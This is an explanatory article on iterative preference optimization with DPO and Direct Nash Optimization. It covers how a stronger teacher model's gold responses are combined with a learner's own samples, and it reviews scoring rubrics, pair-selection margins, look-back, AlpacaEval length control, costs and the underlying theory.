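# Using a teacher model's answers alongside the learner's own samples in iterative preference optimization

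## Training on ranked answers, and where a teacher comes in

Iterative preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The model writes several answers to each prompt, an annotator (usually another model) scores them, and a training step makes the higher-scoring answers more probable relative to the lower-scoring ones. The updated model then repeats the process with a new batch of prompts. In the simplest version, every answer comes from the model being trained, called the learner. Some recipes add one answer per prompt from a stronger model, called the teacher, so that the learner's answers are compared with the teacher's as well as with each other. How much the teacher's answer helps is mostly a question for experiments.

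### Imitation, comparison and the DPO loss

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call $\pi$ a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to minimize the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over that collection. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* that this loss reaches its minimum when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the answers in the dataset. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate those answers, but provides no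 information about which of the model's own habits are faults.

A preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, supplies some of that information. Developers collect pairs partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. The older way of using pairs was to fit a reward model that gives each answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$, then train the policy by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs neither stage. DPO is derived in three steps of algebra.

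They begin with the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then take the usual training goal, high reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a positive number $\beta$ setting the size of the penalty. The policy that best meets this goal is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that expression for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this last term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

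$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The term $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so it measures how far the answer's probability has moved from its value under the reference. The reference is normally a copy of the model from before training, so at the first step both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss on every pair is $-\log \tfrac12$, about 0.69. Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can also fall while the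 chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training ties the model to the reference model. Suppose training continues until the expression inside $\sigma$ corresponds to a 90 percent preference for the chosen answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow 81-fold over their value under the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, they must grow about 3.5 billion-fold, which is less than 8 percent per token when spread over an answer of 300 tokens. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move far from its reference before the loss on a pair levels off.

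### Why developers resample each round

The DPO loss does not depend on who wrote the two answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) count this among the method's attractions in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, and it also lets a teacher model supply answers. Many developers download a public set of pairs written by various other models and train on it once.

As the learner changes during training on a fixed dataset, more and more of the training effort goes into ranking text that it no longer produces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as optimizing "on an irrelevant distribution". Iterative methods address the problem by regenerating the data each round. In round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ answers the prompts, an annotator ranks the answers, and DPO training on the resulting pairs yields $\pi_{t+1}$, which writes the answers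 for the next round. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the latest checkpoint as both the starting point and the frozen reference. In this version, $\beta$ controls how closely the learner is held to the previous round's model, and the original model no longer constrains it directly after the first round.

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model, with DPO on mathematics problems and varied only how often the model that generates answers received the latest weights. Before this training, the model solved 47.4 percent of the problems in the Math500 test set. DPO on answers generated once, before training, raised this to 53.7 percent. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates raised it to 58.9 percent, and refreshing it at every update raised it to 58.7 percent. The difference between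 the last two results is well within the reported standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the answers can apparently be somewhat out of date without harm. This is useful because generating answers in large batches is much easier to organize.

More training on old pairs is no substitute for new samples. Liu and colleagues saw no significant gain from a second or third pass over their first round's pairs, while new rounds with new samples kept helping. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with a related method. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) tested several explanations for the advantage of fresh samples and found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data could account for it alone. Oddly, it also found that training on fixed data made models better at telling which of two answers was preferable but worse at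 writing answers.

An answer is on-policy if the learner's current version wrote it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as another model, a person or a much older version of the learner. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) also counts samples from the SFT model that training started from as on-policy, and notes that the reinforcement learning literature uses a stricter definition. Under the strictest definition, even fresh samples become off-policy after the first update to the model. In practice the distinction is a matter of degree, and a teacher's answer is highly off-policy.

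### What the learner's own samples leave out

On-policy answers contain the learner's current mistakes, roughly as often as it makes them, but nothing that it never writes. In the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, each pair needed one correct and one incorrect solution, so they skipped any problem whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. This excluded roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch. For the problems where every attempt failed, a single correct solution from outside would have been enough to make a pair.

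The same limitation is less stark in open-ended tasks. The annotator can always pick the best of five mediocre answers, and the loss will favour it, but the comparison doesn't show what a good answer would look like. The samples also tend to resemble each other. Li and Khashabi cite findings that a model's answers to one prompt often begin the same way, and they suggest that text from other sources helps partly because it adds variety.

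A teacher's answer can fill these gaps, but the learner may benefit less from it because it is text the learner would rarely write. The optimal policy behind DPO multiplies the reference model's probability by a factor that grows with reward, so an answer that starts with almost no probability needs a very large reward before the policy would produce it often. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) hypothesizes that when both answers in a pair are far from the learner's own writing, the rejected one may show errors the learner would never make, and DPO may fail if the learner gives the chosen one very low probability. The paper suggests a short stage of SFT beforehand as a possible remedy, to make such answers more familiar to the learner.

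*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, offers some evidence for the pessimistic view. It compared two ways of training EuroLLM-9B with the same pipeline. With pairs built from the model's own answers, DPO beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. With pairs built from the answers of another model, aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points, and scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against replacing all of a learner's samples, but it is less relevant to adding one answer to them. The outside model also hardly counts as a teacher, since its name suggests it is a third of the learner's size.

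The question is whether adding one off-policy answer from a stronger model to several on-policy ones gives the learner something it can learn but could not have found by itself. If it does, developers also need to know which comparisons with the teacher's answer to train on, and for how many rounds.

### From SPIN to DNO

In January 2024 Chen and colleagues introduced an early method, Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN). In each round the learner answers prompts from an SFT dataset, and training treats the dataset's answer as the winner and the learner's as the loser, so no annotator is needed. Chen and colleagues describe the winning answers as human-annotated, but the dataset in their experiments, UltraChat200k, consists of dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo models, so in effect they were already comparing the learner with a stronger model. They also acknowledged that a fixed target limits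 the result, because the learner stops improving once its answers match the target. In April 2024 Rosset, Cheng and colleagues dropped the rule that the target always wins in *Direct Nash Optimization*. Their method, DNO, takes its name from game theory because its theoretical form seeks a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. The practical form is DPO in rounds, in which an annotator scores one answer from GPT-4 Turbo and five from the learner, and either side may win. In November 2026 Tsai, Nanda and colleagues published what they believe is the first independent re-implementation of DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 as learners. Their experiments date from the second half of 2024, and they ran each configuration only once.

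### Three jobs for a strong model

A strong model can enter this process in three places. It can write the gold response, which is the usual name for the teacher's answer and is fixed in advance. "Gold" refers to the answer's role, so a gold response may be wrong, or may not be the best of the six. A strong model can also be the annotator, which scores candidates during training, or the evaluation judge, which compares the finished learner with an opponent on a benchmark. These can be different models, but the main DNO experiments used the same model for all three.

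| Experiment | Writes the gold response | Scores the candidates | Judges the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat runs | none used | Athene-RM-8B, a small reward model | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o |
| Rosset and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Tsai and colleagues, main runs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Tsai and colleagues, open-weight annotators | not recorded | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |

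If GPT-4o writes the gold responses, grades the learner's samples and scores the final evaluation, the results are harder to interpret, because the learner can raise its score either by improving or by becoming more like GPT-4o. The term "teacher" can also be misleading, because Tsai and colleagues use it for the annotator, even in runs where the annotator may not have written the gold responses.

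### AlpacaEval 2.0 and its two win rates

Most scores in this literature come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions representative of what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The tested model and a fixed opponent, by default a version of GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo by default, then gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so a score of 50 means parity with the opponent.

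Long answers do well under this scheme. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only the prompt. Telling the default opponent model to be concise lowered its raw win rate against its own standard answers from 50 to 22.9 percent, while telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3 percent.

Their correction is a regression. They fit a logistic model that predicts the judge's verdicts from three things: which model wrote the answer, how the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. Then they set the length term to zero and recompute the average:

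$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the general strengths of the tested model and the opponent, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ describe how strongly difficulty affects each model. The resulting length-controlled (LC) win rate estimates how often the judge would have preferred the tested model if the answers had been equally long. Under the same two prompts, it varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

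Iterative DPO can easily make the raw and LC win rates diverge. After three rounds without a length penalty, Liu and colleagues' model had a raw win rate of 57.6 percent and an LC win rate of 45.5 percent, so it had overtaken GPT-4 only on the raw measure. Its answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's.

Either figure also depends on the judge. In the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the LC win rate was 27.3 percent before training, 53.2 after DPO on fixed data and 83.1 after fully online DPO. With GPT-4o as judge, the rates were 21.3, 38.3 and 60.1. The ranking stayed the same, but the gain from online training shrank from about 56 points to 39. Tsai and colleagues changed both the judge and the opponent. GPT-4o compared their models' answers with its own and, separately, with those of the older GPT-4-0613. Their win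 rates cannot be compared with those of Rosset and colleagues, and the useful comparisons are between runs within each study.

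## Running one round, step by step

Rosset and colleagues tested DNO with GPT-4 Turbo as both teacher and annotator. They trained Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on instruction data. In their main runs, Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o for both roles and trained a Llama and a Mistral chat model.

Both groups took their prompts from the dataset released with *UltraFeedback* (2023), which has about 64,000 prompts from chat logs, synthetic instructions and question-answering sets. The dataset also includes rated answers from older models, but a DNO round needs only the prompts. They split the prompts into three parts of roughly 20,000 and used one part per round, so the learner never writes answers to the same prompt in two rounds. Rosset and colleagues did this partly to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples. They also ran a larger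 experiment with 600,000 prompts and six rounds.

Three rounds raised Orca-2.5's LC win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 10.8 to 22.6 percent. In the runs by Tsai and colleagues, the LC win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent for Llama and from 6.8 to 18.4 percent for Mistral. Readers can compare the effects of individual settings with these total gains.

### Writing the six answers

Before the first round, developers send every prompt to the teacher once and store the gold responses. At the start of round $t$, the learner $\pi_t$ generates five answers to each prompt assigned to that round. Both groups sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts some probability toward tokens the model already favours. They also chose each token from the smallest set that together holds 95 percent of the probability. These settings allow five different answers but exclude very unlikely tokens.

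Some samples are broken. Rosset and colleagues ran a detector for heavy repetition and treated every flagged answer as an automatic negative, so training pushed the learner away from repetition. Tsai and colleagues instead dropped samples with certain degenerate character sequences before scoring, so those samples had no effect on training.

### Scoring them in one query

The annotator receives the prompt and all six answers together and gives each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 6. The rubric is nearly identical in the two studies. An answer earns one point for each of these criteria:

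1. It has the form of an answer and does not repeat itself endlessly or drift into other questions.
2. It is relevant and gives some useful information, even if it is incomplete.
3. It covers a substantial part of the question without rambling.
4. It answers nearly every part correctly and usefully, with few errors and little padding.
5. It is entirely correct, answers everything directly, and is well organized and succinct.
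6. It is also concise, fits the question closely and reflects expert knowledge.

A score of 5 therefore means the annotator found no errors. The last four criteria all favor shorter answers, but the procedure never measures length, and the learners' answers grew longer in both studies.

Rosset and colleagues asked the annotator to justify each score in up to 100 words. Tsai and colleagues wanted a prompt that would also work with Llama and Mistral annotators, and asked only for the scores. They discarded any reply they could not parse or that did not contain one score per answer. GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores, which removed the prompt from the round.

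Researchers disagree about whether to score answers together. *UltraFeedback* used both approaches for different ratings and suggests that seeing all the answers at once gives the annotator points of comparison and steadier standards. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got better results from separate scoring when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one round of DPO. Pairs built from scores given one answer at a time led to an average of 43.5 across five benchmarks, against 41.5 for pairs built from side-by-side scores. Asking the annotator for explanations added less than 0.3 points. The side-by-side queries held only two answers, so the experiment does not directly test a query with six, but it shows that joint scoring is not clearly more accurate. Joint scoring does need only one query per prompt instead of six. Tsai and colleagues always put the gold response last, so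 any bias toward or against that position would affect every gold response in the same way.

### Turning scores into pairs

Both studies use the same basic rule to form pairs. An answer that scores at least 5 can be a positive, and it forms a pair with every other answer to the same prompt that scores at least 2 points lower. One prompt can therefore produce several pairs or none.

The studies make different exceptions to the required margin. Rosset and colleagues lower it to 1 point whenever the positive comes from the learner, because GPT-4 Turbo's own answers rarely scored below 5. With a 2-point margin, a learner's answer could beat the teacher's only by scoring 5 or 6 when the teacher's scored 4 or less. Tsai and colleagues lower the margin only when a learner's answer beats the gold response (S≻T). They cite evidence that GPT-4o rates its own answers highly, although the scores alone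 cannot separate such a bias from a real difference in quality.

Suppose the learner's answers $s_1$ to $s_5$ score 3, 4, 5, 2 and 6, and the gold response scores 5. Then $s_3$, $s_5$ and the gold response qualify as positives.

| Positive (score) | Negatives under the rule of Tsai and colleagues | Extra negative under the rule of Rosset and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold response (5) | $s_1$ (3), $s_4$ (2) | none |
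| $s_3$ (5) | $s_1$ (3), $s_4$ (2) | $s_2$ (4) |
| $s_5$ (6) | $s_1$ (3), $s_2$ (4), $s_4$ (2), gold response (5) | $s_3$ (5) |

Tsai and colleagues' rule gives eight pairs: two in which the teacher beats the learner (T≻S), one in which the learner beats the teacher (S≻T), and five in which one learner sample beats another (S≻S). Rosset and colleagues' rule adds two more S≻S pairs, making ten. Neither rule pairs $s_3$ with the gold response, because the two responses have equal scores.

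The rule gives some prompts and answers much more weight than others. Here $s_5$ is the positive in four of the eight pairs, and the prompt contributes eight times as many training examples as a prompt with one pair. A prompt contributes nothing if no answer scores 5 or if all six answers score 6. The number of new pairs tends to fall as the learner improves. For Mistral, it fell from 63,978 in the first round to 50,911 in the second and 27,261 in the third, although the rounds used parts of about equal size.

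### Why the rule asks for a gap

The gap connects the practical procedure to the theory behind DNO. In the theoretical version, the reward $r_t(x,y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ beats a fresh answer from the current learner. When training compares two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it does not treat the better one as a certain winner. Its target is instead

$$\sigma\big(r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2)\big).$$

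Because both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target is at most $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. The DPO loss used in practice corresponds to a target of 1 for every pair.

Rosset and colleagues reduce this difference by multiplying all rewards and the penalty coefficient (the $\beta$ of DPO) by the same constant. This leaves the ideal next policy unchanged but moves the targets toward 0 or 1. With a constant of 10, for example, a reward difference of 0.5 gives a target of 0.99, while a difference of 0.1 gives only 0.73. But a large constant weakens their mathematical guarantee about how closely a model trained on limited data will match the ideal policy. Keeping only pairs with large reward differences allows a smaller constant.

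Tsai and colleagues note that a gap of 2 points on the rubric is not a measured difference in the probability of winning. They also kept $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout and did not test how its best value depends on the margin. The theory therefore supports preferring clear differences but does not establish that 2 points is the right number.

Some direct evidence supports filtering. Rosset and colleagues trained Orca-2.5 for one pass on all 63,000 ready-made UltraFeedback pairs and, separately, on the 42,000 pairs whose scores differed by at least 1 point out of 10. The model trained on the smaller set had a win rate of 11.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.6 percent for the full set, despite fewer training steps. One plausible reason is that annotators are more likely to misrank answers that are close in quality.

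### Adding pairs from earlier rounds

From the second round onward, developers mix in some pairs from earlier rounds, a step called look-back. Both studies add at most 30 percent of the training pairs from the previous round, 15 percent of those from the round before it, and half the share again for each earlier round. This is meant to stop the learner from returning to habits that earlier rounds discouraged. The old pairs keep their original answers and scores, so they become more off-policy as the learner changes.

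These percentages can make old pairs a large part of the data. In Tsai and colleagues' procedure, the percentages apply to the earlier round's whole training set, including the old pairs already in it. With the maximum look-back, Mistral's second round would use about 70,100 pairs. The third would use about 57,900, and fewer than half would be new, because the learner was producing few new pairs by then.

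### Training and resetting the reference

The learner then trains for one pass over the combined pairs with the DPO loss. Tsai and colleagues used 32 pairs per update and trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model and leaves its original weights unchanged. Every pair starts at the same DPO loss, so the rubric determines which pairs enter training but not how much each one counts.

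After training, Tsai and colleagues merge the added matrices into the model to produce $\pi_{t+1}$, which also becomes the reference for the next round. Resetting the reference has a theoretical justification. The ideal update maximizes the win rate against $\pi_t$ minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$. A policy identical to $\pi_t$ wins half of its comparisons and incurs no penalty, so it scores one half. The best policy must score at least as much, and because the penalty is never negative, it must win at least half of its comparisons with $\pi_t$ under the annotator's true preferences. A real round may fall short of this guarantee because it has limited data and rough scores.

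Updating the reference each round can also carry mistakes forward. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that if noisy preferences distort $\pi_t$, the distortion becomes part of the next round's reference and can grow in later rounds. Rosset and colleagues raised the same concern about scoring errors and said the only remedy was to return to the round that introduced them.

They also tested whether training in rounds matters when the pairs stay the same. They pooled all the pairs from a three-round run, shuffled them and trained the initial model on them in a single pass. The pooled run's LC win rate on AlpacaEval was 18.6 percent, compared with 22.6 percent for the original run. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions that a model grades from 1 to 10, the pooled run did better, averaging 7.70 compared with 7.48. AlpacaEval has about ten times as many prompts, so its result is probably more reliable,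 but the conflict makes this modest evidence for training in rounds.

### How many samples to draw

Tsai and colleagues varied the number of learner answers per prompt, with Llama as the learner and GPT-4o as the judge and opponent.

| Learner answers per prompt | LC win rate (%) | Selected pairs | S≻S pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.9 | 6,733 | 0 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 28,346 | 7,793 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 68,524 | 33,379 |
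| 7 | 44.2 | 68,819 | 45,614 |

The results span only 2.1 points and show no trend. The main Llama run also used five samples, in a slightly different configuration, and reached 45.3 percent, 1.4 points above the five-sample run in the table. Differences of this size could easily come from chance or small changes in the setup.

The largest setting had about ten times as many pairs as the smallest, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of extra samples. At 32 pairs per update, 6,733 pairs give about 210 updates and 68,819 give about 2,150. The one-sample run did surprisingly well with so few updates and no S≻S pairs. A single run cannot show that one sample is as good as five, but it suggests that developers with small budgets should try fewer than five first.

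Drawing far more samples does not necessarily help either. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 400 answers per prompt, using a reward model as the annotator and no gold response. When they followed the common rule of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, Llama 3 8B Instruct performed worse as the number of samples grew. They then kept the best answer as the positive but used the worst of five random samples as the negative. With 400 samples, this change raised the LC win rate from 42.0 to 49.1 percent.

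The worst of 400 answers is usually so bad that the model learns little from avoiding it. Xiao and colleagues found that training on pairs of the best and worst answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, which suggests overfitting to easy comparisons. DNO avoids the most extreme form of this problem because it trains on every pair that meets the margin. More samples mostly give it more pairs, and the average scores of its positives and negatives barely changed when the number of samples rose from one to seven.

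### How large the gap should be

In a separate experiment, Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum margin from 1 to 5 points.

| Minimum margin | LC win rate (%) | Selected pairs | Average score of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6 | 148,764 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 37.7 | 55,402 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 24,926 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 37.4 | 13,575 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 38.1 | 1,815 | 0.92 |

The LC win rate again changed little, by at most 2.4 points, while the number of pairs fell by a factor of about 80. The average score of the positives stayed close to 6, so a larger margin mainly selected worse negatives. These runs used separate scripts and a limit of 2,000 updates per round, so they can be compared only with each other. The run with the usual margin of 2 scored 6.2 points below the five-sample run in the previous table, which had the same margin, so implementation differences and chance evidently affected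 the results more than the margin did.

He and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the number of pairs about equal. On their scale from 0 to 9, pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points gave an average benchmark score 1.3 points higher than pairs that differed by 1, and 5.4 points higher than pairs that differed by 4 or more. The two findings are compatible, partly because a minimum margin of 1 also admits all the pairs with larger gaps, whereas He and colleagues tested small, medium and large gaps separately. Their result favours a moderate gap, and the DNO default of 2 is reasonable, although the two scales are not equivalent.

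The quality of the positive appears to matter more than the exact score gap. He et al. compared pairs with similar score gaps but different absolute scores. Training on positives that scored 8 or 9 gave an average result 9.4 points higher than training on positives that scored 6 or less. This supports DNO's rule that a positive must score at least 5 out of 6, though neither DNO study tested other thresholds.

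The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a larger effect than either the number of samples or the margin. Tsai and colleagues tried two rates, one ten times the other, and found that win rates against GPT-4-0613 differed by 5 to 10 points. They chose the lower rate for most DNO runs. Rosset and colleagues mostly used the higher one but had to reduce it in later rounds. Developers who copy the pair rules but not the learning rate could get very different results.

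### What happens without look-back

Removing look-back had a much larger effect than changing the number of samples or the margin. Tsai and colleagues tested this with a Llama model that had first gone through SFT. After three rounds, its LC win rate against GPT-4o was 44.9 percent with look-back and 35.0 percent without it, a drop of 9.9 points. Against GPT-4-0613, the drop was 18.9 points.

The raw win rates fell much less, by 3.5 points against GPT-4o and 1.9 against GPT-4-0613. The run without look-back also produced shorter answers, averaging about 2,500 characters instead of 4,300. Much of the apparent benefit of look-back therefore depends on how the LC measure adjusts for length, and nobody has checked that adjustment for answers this long.

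Tsai and colleagues suggest that a learner trained without pairs from earlier rounds returns to faults those rounds had penalized, but they measured only overall scores, not the faults. Removing look-back also means fewer pairs and fewer updates. That seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in score, because the one-sample run had far fewer pairs than the five-sample run and scored about the same. But the one-sample run kept look-back and started from a different model. A better test would replace the old pairs with an equal number of new ones.

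Look-back requires no additional sampling or scoring, so it is worth keeping on the current evidence. The shares of 30 and 15 percent are less certain because neither study tested other values.

### Time and money

Tsai and colleagues' full procedure needs about two API calls per prompt, one to write the gold response and one to score the six answers. For 63,967 prompts this comes to about 128,000 calls, and they recorded about 126,000. A second run on the same prompts could reuse the gold responses and make about half as many calls.

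Three rounds took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 data-centre graphics processors. In each round, generating the learner's answers took 3 to 4 hours, scoring took 5 to 6 hours, or about 2 when many queries ran at once, and training took 6 to 8 hours.

Scoring was the most expensive listed item in Rosset and colleagues' larger experiment. Each of the six rounds covered about 100,000 prompts and cost about $34,000 for GPT-4 scoring and $6,000 for the learner's samples. The total was about $240,000, excluding training and the gold responses. For each prompt, GPT-4 read about 4,500 tokens and wrote about 600, much of which was probably the written justifications that Tsai and colleagues later left out. The final model reached an LC win rate of 33.1 percent against GPT-4 Turbo, about 10 points above the three-round run on UltraFeedback. The experiment changed both the number of prompts and the number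 of rounds, so it does not show which produced the gain. Rosset and colleagues suspected that adding rounds helped more than adding prompts to each round, but they did not test this thoroughly.

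## What the teacher's answer changes in the training signal

In the theory behind DNO, each round has the same goal whether the answers come from the learner, a teacher or anyone else. The practical version loses this property because it trains on a limited set of win-or-lose labels, so adding a teacher's answer changes how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each of the learner's answers.

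### The exact update

DNO's theory starts from a preference function $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that the annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ as an answer to prompt $x$. The reward described earlier, an answer's win rate against the current learner, is an average of these probabilities:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

This reward does not require the answers to form a single ranking. An annotator might prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, and each answer would still have a definite win rate against a given learner. The reward also changes during training, because an answer that usually beats the first round's learner may beat a later one only half the time.

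The ideal next policy makes each answer more or less probable according to its reward:

$$\pi^\star_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}}{Z_t(x)}$$

The number $\eta$ plays the role of $\beta$ in DPO, and $Z_t(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To approximate this policy, Rosset and colleagues turn the problem into a regression. As in the derivation of DPO, any policy $\pi$ has an implicit reward, $\hat r(y) = \eta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$, apart from a term that cancels in comparisons. Training adjusts $\pi$ until the implicit rewards differ by as much as the real ones do. For answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the loss compares a predicted preference $\hat z$ with a target $z = \sigma(r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2))$:

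$$\ell = -z \log \hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z), \qquad \hat z = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\big)$$

This loss is smallest when $\hat z = z$, whoever wrote the two answers. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to exact measurements, the choice of points does not change the line. If the targets are exact and the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal policy, developers can include a teacher's answers without changing the goal. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, does not allow this because it averages over answers from the policy being trained.

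The formula also limits how much one round can raise the probability of a gold response. The learner's answers win half of their comparisons with each other on average, so their average reward is one half. $Z_t(x)$ is therefore at least $e^{1/(2\eta)}$, and even an answer that always wins can become at most $e^{1/(2\eta)}$ times more probable. With $\eta = 0.1$ that factor is about 148, which is an increase of less than 2 percent per token for an answer of 300 tokens. If the learner gives each token of a gold response a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-90}$, and multiplying that by 148 makes no practical difference.

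So even an ideal learner would almost never write the gold response word for word. Any benefit must come from generalization, where training on one text also changes the probabilities of related texts. The same is true of any single long answer, but the learner already writes many answers similar to its own samples.

### How much data the regression needs

The source of the answers does affect how much data the learner needs. Rosset and colleagues prove that, after training on $N$ pairs, the learned policy satisfies

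$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi_{t+1}, \pi^\star_{t+1}\big)^2\Big] \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\mathfrak{C}_t\, R_{\max}^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

Here $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers. $R_{\max}$ limits how far log-probabilities can move in a round, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could select, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The source of the answers enters through $\mathfrak{C}_t$, the concentrability coefficient. Let $e(y) = \log \frac{\pi^\star_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}$ be the learned policy's error on an answer. Then

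$$\mathfrak{C}_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi^\star_{t+1},\, y_2 \sim \pi_{t+1}}\big[(e(y_1) - e(y_2))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \mu_1,\, y_2 \sim \mu_2}\big[(e(y_1) - e(y_2))^2\big]},$$

where both averages also run over prompts, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the sources of the two training answers.

The numerator of the fraction measures the errors that matter, which are those on answers the ideal and learned policies would write, while the denominator measures errors on the training answers, which training can correct. If the coefficient is large, the learned policy could fit the training data well and still be wrong about its own typical answers. Doubling the coefficient doubles the number of pairs needed for the same bound.

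Fine-tuning usually changes a model only moderately, so the ideal policy and the learned policy both stay fairly close to $\pi_t$. Samples from $\pi_t$ therefore cover the relevant answers well, whereas a teacher's answers mostly reveal errors on text that neither policy would write. For this reason, Rosset and colleagues favour drawing both answers from sources close to the current learner. They note that the theory of fitting a separate Bradley-Terry reward model instead supports using two distinct sources.

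One teacher answer among six does little harm by this measure. Six candidates form 15 possible pairs, ten of which contain only the learner's answers. If training used all 15 equally, the denominator would be at least two-thirds of its value for learner-only pairs, so the coefficient could rise by at most half. There is no such limit on the rise when all the learner's answers are replaced. However, the scoring rule changes these shares, and in the first Mistral round of Tsai and colleagues, about 70 percent of the new pairs included the gold response.

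Under the coverage argument, a teacher's answer can also help. If the ideal policy gives substantial probability to a kind of answer that the learner rarely writes, the teacher's answer can correct errors that the learner's samples would miss. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss leaves a policy unconstrained on answers outside the training data, and they recommend adding more high-quality answers. In their experiment, two stages with better winning answers produced a model that beat ordinary DPO in 58.6 percent of comparisons. Those answers were the best of the model's own samples, so the result supports using better winners but does not show that a teacher should write them.

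Tsai and colleagues add that the bound is informative only when the coefficient is small, and that nobody can guarantee this for a neural network. The theory supports keeping most answers close to the learner's own, but it cannot provide a limit on the number of gold responses.

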